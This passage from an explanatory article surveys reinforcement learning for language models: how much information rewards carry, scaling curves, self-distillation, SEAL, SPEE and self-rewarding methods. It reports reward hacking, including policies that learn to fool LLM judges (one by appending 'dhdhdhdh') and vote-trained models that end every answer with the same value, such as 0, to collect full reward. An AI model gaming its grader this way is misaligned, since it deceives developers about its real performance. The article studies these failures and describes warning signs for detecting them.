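bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% the average is about 0.08 bits, because the policy nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a million-token attempt yields no more than a ten-token one.

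| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column is $-\log_2 p$, which grows as the correct answer becomes less likely. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compares the two columns in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. Pretraining resembles the right-hand column because the text always contains the correct next token. Above a 50% success rate, the pass-or-fail result carries more information, but Patel thinks this advantage comes too late in training to matter much. He infers from the scaling laws for pretraining that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. If so, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 would spend most of its training at success rates where a reward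 carries almost no information.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. He estimates that each token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, which is 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens and a millionth of a bit per token for an agent task that takes a million tokens.

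Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of what a model learns from web text is as trivial as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still improve a model greatly on the tasks developers train it on, but will produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

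### One score for every step

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, criticises this kind of training in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, training reinforces every step in those three, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

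His description is accurate for a single attempt, but the errors partly cancel over many attempts. Suppose half of a policy's attempts at a problem contain a certain detour, which lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%. Half of all attempts succeed, so GRPO gives each correct attempt a score of +1 and each wrong one −1. Attempts with the detour score −0.2 on average and the others +0.2, so training discourages the detour. But each individual score is five times as large as these averages, so it takes roughly 100 attempts to distinguish the difference from chance. A step with half the effect needs four times as many attempts, and a long solution contains thousands of steps. If a detour doesn't affect the result, its scores average out to 0 and training doesn't discourage it.

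The obvious remedy is to score each step, but Karpathy argues that nobody has a simple automatic rule for giving partial credit. Laboratories therefore ask another language model to judge the steps, and the policy learns to produce steps that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case he recalls, the reward jumped to a perfect score because the policy had begun to end its solutions with "dhdhdhdh", and the judge rated those solutions as correct. Karpathy still considers reinforcement learning better than the earlier method of imitating human answers, because it can find solutions that no person would have written.

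### Whether a few bits are enough

The information argument is strongest if training has to put new knowledge into the model. A policy that lacks the boiling point of a compound can learn it from pass-or-fail results only by guessing until it hits the right number. But if the policy already has the skills it needs and uses them at the wrong times, training has to supply much less information, such as the roughly 10 bits it takes to choose one of 1,000 strategies.

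A long training run supplies far more than that. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have yielded at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or less than one megabyte. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 30 trillion bits that Ord's estimates imply for GPT-4's pretraining, but it is ample for learning when to check a calculation or try another method. Patel uses the same reasoning to explain why reinforcement learning so often seems to bring out skills the model already had. If the model almost never succeeded at first, the rewards would carry too little information for it to learn anything.

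Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for this kind of selection in a model's solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, sampled 16 solutions per question from the model before and after training, and had a language model sort the solutions by strategy. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies in its 16 solutions, and the trained model used the same one of those three every time.

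However, 12.7% of the trained policy's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. In one programming task, the base model always compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained policy's 16 solutions used binary search, which is much faster on long lists. Some of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than invented during training, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time.

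Chess makes this easier to see, because researchers can read off the probability a model gives to every legal move. Partly for this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised correct moves from near-zero probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves. So a reward of only a few bits can do more than strengthen answers a model already prefers, though less reliably.

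Cheng and colleagues' results also fit Ord's guess that gains outside the training domain are unreliable. Training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics. But when Qwen and a Gemma model from Google were trained on identical problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other subjects. The results don't show that gains outside the training domain become rarer as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

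### What the scaling curves predict

If each attempt teaches little, it matters how much more attempts will improve the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. They report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of chip. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which worked repeatedly through about 53,000 mathematics problems.

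They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is accuracy after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, take a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and $B = 2$. It reaches 45% after 2,000 hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58.2% after 8,000. Another 8,000 hours would add only 1.3 points.

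Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000. Researchers can therefore compare training recipes from shorter runs, and the predicted ranking can differ from the early one. For example, larger batches of problems and longer attempts both slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.

The ceiling $A$ is an estimate of average single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection, and it applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. It doesn't limit pass@k or what the model could learn from other data. In one comparison, the researchers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of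 the reinforcement learning computation.

Some of the improvements make sense in terms of bits. The ceiling rose when the researchers excluded problems from a batch if every attempt at them got the same reward, and rose again when they permanently dropped problems that the policy solved at least 90% of the time. But once they combined all their best choices, undoing any one of them usually left the ceiling almost unchanged and mainly slowed training, so it is hard to tell which changes really raise a ceiling and which only help a weaker recipe.

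Later studies give reasons to doubt that the ceiling can be found early. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line (accuracy against the logarithm of computation) to 200 steps of training, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they trained for another 150 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, which has no ceiling, while one also trained on programming levelled off. Shen and colleagues concluded that the ceiling can't be identified without very long runs and used the straight line instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same S-shaped curve to a model that trains on theorems, but uses the fitted ceiling only as an additional measure because nobody can observe the true one.

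What a model learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter at least as much as how the reinforcement learning is done. In the chess experiments, the loss at the end of pretraining (a measure of how badly the model predicts moves) predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning well. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The information argument suggests this would happen, since a model that succeeds more often gets more information from each reward. But as the training budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

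For frontier models, the public evidence is much weaker. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation per answer. In an online version, *How well does RL scale*, he estimates that a gain as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

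Ord attributes the slow scaling partly to the small amount of information in each reward, but that explanation is incomplete. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining to gain the same information, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve flattens only if the information gained per unit of computation keeps falling during training, which can happen if attempts grow longer or if the policy gets close to solving everything in the training set.

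A smooth scaling curve in one setting also does not guarantee one in another. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs, not language models, on two video games. The average game score was hard to predict, but a rating based on how often one program outscored another rose steadily with computation. In one of the games, the best model size briefly moved against the overall trend. The researchers argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment.

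### Learning from an error message or a correct solution

Instead of collecting more verdicts, a developer can give the policy more information about each attempt. Self-distillation from feedback does this with two copies of the same model:

1. The policy attempts a problem in the ordinary way.
2. A second copy gets the problem together with something the policy didn't have, such as an error message or a correct solution.
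3. The informed copy goes through the policy's attempt and, at each token, computes the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the policy's own probabilities towards those of the informed copy.

Suppose a program should subtract 2 from 5, but the model wrote a plus sign. A test returns a message that the result was 7 instead of 3. Without the message, the model gave the plus sign a probability of 80%. With it, the same model might give the plus sign 5% and the minus sign 90%. The probabilities of most other tokens are probably similar with and without the message, so the update mainly affects the incorrect sign. A pass-or-fail reward would have lowered the probability of the whole program.

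This only works if the model is good enough to use the feedback. If the informed copy can't find the mistake either, its probabilities are no better as a target. In analysing their answer-hint method, Shi and colleagues similarly argue that improvement stops once the informed copy's advantage has shrunk to the size of the errors that training makes in copying it.

Their experiments compare several kinds of extra information. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on science questions after one hour and ten hours of training.

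| What the informed copy sees | Chemistry, 1 h | Chemistry, 10 h | Biology, 1 h | Biology, 10 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No informed copy (GRPO) | 48.0% | 73.9% | 30.5% | 68.1% |
| The policy's own correct attempt | 66.4% | 81.4% | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| A stronger model's solution | 72.5% | 78.4% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| The policy's own reasoning, with the answer as a hint | 73.8% | 82.9% | 55.1% | 69.0% |

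The extra information made learning much faster. Its effect on the final result is less clear, because GRPO had nearly caught up in biology after ten hours but was still nine points behind in chemistry. Training on solutions from a stronger model worked well at first but then fell behind, perhaps because the solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model couldn't easily reproduce. These figures use each method's best test score within the time limit, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in normal use.

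The added information still comes from outside the model. A correct answer between 0 and 999 can carry about 10 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for a pass-or-fail verdict when the model succeeds 1% of the time, but someone has to know the answer. Using the model's own correct attempts requires only a verifier, but doesn't help with problems the model never solves. Error messages can help on those problems if a compiler or test suite is available to produce them.

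### SEAL: rewarding useful training data

In all the methods so far, a fixed procedure turns an attempt into a change to the weights. SEAL (2025), a framework from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets the model influence that change. According to The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder*, the model reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of what the text implies. This material, which the researchers call a self-edit, can also include training settings. The model is briefly trained on the self-edit and then tested. Reinforcement learning keeps only the self-edits that improved the result and trains the model to write more like them.

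With Qwen2.5-7B, SEAL scored 47% on a text comprehension test, against 33.5% for a comparison method. Material the model wrote itself worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a separate test on reasoning puzzles, Llama 3.2-1B chose from a fixed list of training settings and data-processing methods. It solved 72.5% of the puzzles after being trained to make those choices, and 20% without that training.

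SEAL gets around the information limit by training the model on every token of its self-edits, though each self-edit still earns only one reward. The few bits from these rewards train the model to write good study notes, a skill that can help with later passages. This is closer to recursive improvement than anything R1-Zero did, because a lasting change to the model affects how it produces its next update.

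Each reward takes a lot of compute because it requires a small training run and a test. Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so evaluating 1,000 in sequence would take between 8 and 12.5 hours. The model's accuracy on earlier passages also fell as it trained on new ones, which is a serious problem for a system meant to keep learning.

In SEAL, the model writes its own training material, called self-edits, but people supply the passages it learns from and the test that decides which self-edits count as improvements. The Decoder's description of SEAL as a way for models to improve "without outside help" is therefore only partly right.

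### Learning from stored experience

Ordinary reinforcement learning discards each attempt after the update, along with anything a reader might have learned from it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Large Language Models via Progressive Experience Evolution*, save those lessons in writing before they train the model on them. Their method, SPEE, works as follows:

1. The policy makes several attempts at each problem, and an answer key sorts them into correct and wrong.
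2. The same model reads a selection of the attempts and writes short general lessons, both about what worked and about mistakes to avoid.
3. The model merges similar lessons and resolves contradictions. To test a new lesson, the researchers add it to the prompt and measure whether accuracy rises on a separate set of problems. They discard lessons that don't help.
4. After several rounds, self-distillation trains the policy to answer as it would with the lessons in its prompt.
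5. Ordinary GRPO training follows.

A model that learns from the full solution to a problem can pick up details that are useless elsewhere, or learn to justify an answer it has already been given. Step 3 of SPEE addresses this by keeping a lesson only if it helps with other problems.

The researchers tested SPEE on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.87, 6.96 and 6.53 points, respectively. After self-distillation, the models failed all eight attempts on fewer problems, so GRPO had more problems to learn from. But SPEE beat GRPO alone by an average of only 1.16 points with the same number of training steps and attempts, so GRPO alone achieved roughly four-fifths of the improvement.

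SPEE also needs more checked answers than GRPO, because it uses one set to sort the attempts and another to test the lessons. The model writes and edits the lessons without human help, but it needs an answer key to check which ones are true.

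## Letting the model grade its own answers

An answer key limits training to problems that someone has already solved. Several groups have therefore kept the human-written problems, thrown away the answers, and computed the reward from the model's own output. They reward an attempt if it agrees with the model's other attempts, if the model is confident in it, or if it passes the model's review.

### Rewards without an answer key

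The most common choice is a vote. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the policy makes several attempts at a problem, and the most frequent final answer stands in for the correct one. If $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, its reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most frequent answer among } a_1,\dots,a_G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

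These rewards go into GRPO as usual. If four of eight attempts answer X, two answer Y and two answer Z, each X attempt scores +1 and each of the others −1, whichever answer is right. If all three answers were wrong, grading with an answer key would give GRPO no training signal from this group. A vote gives a signal unless all the attempts agree, so on problems too hard for the policy, it pushes the policy towards a wrong answer.

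*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards confidence. At each position in an attempt, the model gives a probability to every one of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. A model with no idea what comes next would give each token $1/V$. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the actual probabilities $\pi_t(v)$ are from this even spread, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the attempt:

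$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(v)}$$

The reward formula doesn't use the correct answer. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the reward is 0 when the model splits probability evenly between them, 0.51 for a 90/10 split and 1.61 for a 99/1 split.

A model can also judge its own answers, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Judging differs from voting and confidence because checking an answer can involve new work, such as redoing a calculation.

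### How a vote becomes a certainty

Suppose a policy answers X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.3 and Z with 0.2. X usually wins the vote, so training makes X more probable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out by how much. They assume a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the current policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded attempt by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is still 1. If the majority answer had probability $p$, it now has

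$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer (its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers) by $e$, or about 2.72. X starts at odds of 1 to 1. Its odds are 2.72 to 1 after one round, a probability of 0.73, and 7.39 to 1 after two, a probability of 0.88. Y and Z still split the rest 3 to 2.

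| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If X is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 88% in two rounds. If Y is correct, it falls from 30% to 7%. The average reward is the same in both cases because it is the probability that the model answers X.

He and colleagues prove that repeating this drives the majority answer's probability to 1. The proof needs two assumptions:

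1. The majority answer never changes.
2. Each real update, which goes only part of the way to the best policy, covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance.

The main text states the second assumption more weakly, as a probability that rises at every step. This isn't enough, because a rising probability could level off below 1, but the proof in the appendix uses the stronger version. Under that version, the probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, which is $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every update is carried to completion.

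To test the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. For each problem, the majority answer never changed. The model's probability of giving that answer started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

Most training uses much smaller groups, in which the first assumption is less safe. In groups of eight from the policy above, X wins outright only 59% of the time, Y 16% and Z 5%, and the rest are ties. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the error that remains when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. More attempts reduce the sampling error, but they conclude that the remaining error generally can't even be identified without outside supervision. Their method therefore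 addresses only the sampling error, by making updates more cautious when the vote is sensitive to sampling. It matched or beat the strongest existing version of TTRL in 24 of 30 comparisons.

### The rise and the collapse

The theorem alone doesn't imply a large drop in accuracy. If training only made the model settle on its most common answer to each problem, its final accuracy would equal the share of problems where that answer is correct. For a reasonably good model, that share is usually higher than its single-attempt accuracy. But long training runs have ended with accuracy far below that share.

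He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using votes among eight attempts as the reward. On three sets of competition problems, the model at first kept up with a run that used the answer key, and sometimes did better. Then its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the drift penalty and the number of attempts, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

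Training collapsed sooner when more attempts voted on each problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole first pass with eight or fewer. A larger group identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training pushes towards that answer more consistently. The drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 32 attempts per problem. With training on votes, accuracy peaked at roughly double the base model's. On two easier collections, this peak matched the peak from training with the answer key. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with the answer key, and then fell, while the run with the answer key kept slowly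 improving. Training on one of the easier collections for more than two passes also led to collapse.

After the collapse, the DAPO model produced what looked like random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. This maximizes the reward as written, because identical answers always win a unanimous vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example, from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of vote training on science questions. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose for a question about the ingredients of a sugar solution, and derived the right formula for another about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases it gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

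The rewards based on confidence fail in their own ways. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and data:

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole attempt | Answers became too short |
| Average log probability per token | Text became repetitive |
| Low uncertainty at each token | Text became repetitive |

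The third row follows from multiplying the token probabilities. If each token has probability 0.9, an attempt of 10 tokens has a total probability of 35%, and an attempt of 100 tokens has 0.003%. Averaging per token removes the advantage of short answers, but repetition raises the average because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

He and colleagues conclude that all these methods inevitably collapse, which goes slightly further than their evidence. In their tuning experiments, self-certainty stayed stable at every group size, although it improved little. Their theory also fits self-certainty less well, since a less probable attempt can score higher on self-certainty than a more probable one.

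### Why some runs last longer

The starting model matters because training on votes mostly strengthens the answer the model is already most likely to give. He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, using one of the confidence rewards. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

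A model should therefore gain more, and train for longer before collapsing, if the answers it gives most often are usually correct. Comparisons between models broadly support this. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still had more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Greater size didn't help, though. Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, perhaps because larger models learn the shortcut faster.

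The number of training problems matters at least as much. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more always collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small sets stay stable because training on a problem stops once all attempts at it give the same answer, and a set of 32 problems soon reaches this point. With thousands of problems, they suggest, some disagreement always remains, and the policy can reduce it everywhere at once by learning to give the same answer regardless of the question.

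*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the idea that collapse comes from this link between problems. In its experiments, collapse no longer happened after removing the direction of change that all the problems share, and returned when that direction was put back. Collapse also grew with the size of the training set and with how spread out the base model's initial answers were.

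However, size can't be the whole explanation. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no reward hacking in three passes. In one version, they chose the easy problems by how strongly the base model's attempts agreed, which needs no answer key. The result was comparable to training with correct answers on all of DAPO. The model had specialised training in mathematics, so its most common answer was probably already right on most of these problems.

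For the small stable runs, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and more than 40% of its attempts gave that answer. After 100 training steps, the majority answers were still all wrong, yet accuracy on other competition problems had improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from these votes. It may have learned something more general, such as a better answer format, and Qwen models are known to improve even with random rewards.

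Part of the explanation may be that many attempts can still get the correct reward when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong: three answer 12, and the other five each give a different answer. The vote picks 12 and wrongly rewards three attempts, but the other five correctly earn 0. This benefit disappears as the model answers 12 more often, because fewer wrong attempts fall outside the majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why rewards from votes track those from a real verifier, and when they could replace one.

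The best evidence that voting can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences comes from training on the test problems without their answers. Before He and colleagues applied TTRL to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 100 passes, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on about 51% of them, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, the model's average single-attempt accuracy was 68.1%. If every problem had kept its initial majority answer, accuracy couldn't have gone far above 51%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on about five problems. Training on some problems apparently improved the model's preferences on others. The gain is large but rests on 30 problems and one specialised family of models. Shafayat and colleagues trained on test problems in a similar way and found a modest improvement over an ordinary majority vote.

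Several groups have tried to improve the vote itself. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and separately discourages unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of attempts to one answer and ignores the rest, which may include the correct one. These changes can reduce noise, but they can't show whether a confident policy is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, which adds information from outside the policy and can overturn a popular mistake.

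### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use collapse to estimate which of several base models will benefit most from reinforcement learning. The reliable way to find out is to train them all. The researchers instead train each model on votes, with settings that make it collapse quickly, and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which they call the Model Collapse Step.

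The test covered seven models from three families. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. Finding that step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for fully training them. But three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so a high correlation mostly requires separating weak models from strong ones. It is less clear whether the measure can predict which of two strong models would gain more.

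The paper says the measure needs no correct answers, but as defined it does, because checking whether a reward is correct requires comparing the attempt with ground truth. A developer could instead record when the votes become almost unanimous, which needs no answers, but the paper validated the version that does need them. The Model Collapse Step is also not a good point to stop a real training run, because when fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, the majority answer is wrong on practically every problem.

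### When checking is easier than solving

A model can improve by grading its own answers only if it recognises correct answers better than it produces them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems, and as a judge it accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54% of all answers (36% correct and 18% wrong), so keeping only those raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and its judgments would be useless as a reward.

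The gap between generating and verifying answers is largest when a short routine can confirm a solution that is hard to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can require a long search, but checking one only requires following the route. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them. Facts are harder to check, because a model that doesn't know when a battle took place usually can't confirm a proposed date either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that found no gap for Qwen-2 on factual questions, but disputes that this holds for facts in general.

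The model also has to be capable enough. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap across several model families. For small or early models, including Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method, even though the models solved a fair number of the problems. With some methods, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Models also judged more reliably when they reasoned before giving a verdict than when they just picked an option.

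He and colleagues tested self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base 4,000 puzzles, and each model checked its own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge, but reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Neither model collapsed during the run, and both did much better than when they were trained with a confidence reward.

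The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one judge prompt and failed with another. The successful prompt tells the model not to search for its own solution and lists the checks in order, including calculating the result, so people had written the verifier in English and the model carried it out. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions worked with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

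Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had seen the same sensitivity with Qwen2.5-7B in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. The model eventually learned to fool the judge under three of the four prompts they tried for Countdown. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did with an exact checking program.

They also tried their method, which later papers call RLSR, on harder mathematics. They had a model generate 9,000 practice variants of integration problems from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged the solutions, seeing only the final answer so that the model being trained couldn't persuade it with an explanation. The trained model scored 43% on the exam, 8% better than before, and GPT-4o scored 42%. With only 20 exam questions, a one-point lead doesn't show that the trained model is better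 than GPT-4o, and it had practised on variants of the exam's own questions. Progress also levelled off, probably because the judge never improved.

In a related experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that was already better than GPT-4o at these problems. The model's score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when the researchers stopped to save money. This is good evidence that a judge can be useful without being the better solver, but the result isn't strictly self-improvement because GPT-4o is a separate and larger model.

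On simpler integrals with known solutions, the self-judging model wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet training still worked. At those rates, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, a clear enough difference to learn from. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. If some trick makes the judge accept a wrong answer every time, that answer receives 1.0, more than the average for a correct answer. An average error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of whether a judge will stay reliable during training.

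A loop that improves the solver may also leave the judge behind. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions. They then measured how accurately each model judged solutions by another model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
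|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models became no better at judging when they learned to solve problems. The largest improved almost as much as it did from direct training in judging, so the two skills may be less separate in larger models. Learning to judge did help with solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems after training only as a judge and 38.9% after training only as a solver. The judge-trained version's solutions were about a quarter as long, but it scored 11.7% on AIME 2025, against 18.1% for the solver-trained version. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average, 40.3%. The experiments used an answer key to mark the judgments, so they show how to build a better judge but not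 how to do without people's answers.

Writing and summarising tasks have no final answer to vote on or calculate. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write four responses to each prompt and compare them in pairs. A response's reward was its share of wins. Models tend to favour a response because of its position, so *SERL* swapped the order in half the comparisons. They also tend to favour longer text, so it counted only pairs of similar length. The model earned a second reward when its individual comparisons agreed with its overall ranking.

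After a few dozen training steps, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions that corrects for answer length, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. The reward for judging measures agreement with the model's own ranking, so it has the same weakness as a majority vote. The run was also too short to rule out the collapse that He et al. and Shafayat et al. saw after hundreds of steps.

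### Signs of collapse and when to stop

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether such a run is going well, because the reward rises during both useful training and collapse. Even a nearly perfect vote reward can be harmless. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem agreed almost completely, and the model stayed accurate. The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising, or suddenly jumps, while accuracy falls on problems outside the training set.

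Measuring that accuracy requires only a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used it to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as performance on their other test sets. With one attempt per problem, chance alone can easily move the score on a set this small by about four points. A developer should therefore make several attempts at each problem, save copies of the model regularly, and return to the best copy once accuracy has fallen over several tests in a row.

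Other signs don't require correct answers:

- The model gives the same final answer to unrelated problems. Counting the most common answers across a batch would have exposed the model that always answered 0.
- The model's output probabilities suddenly move much further from those of the base model. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, this happened exactly when accuracy began to fall.
- Answers quickly become very short or repetitive, especially with a confidence reward.
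- A judge starts accepting answers that it would previously have rejected. Simonds and colleagues saw this in the runs where the policy had learned to fool the judge, by comparing the verdicts with an exact check.

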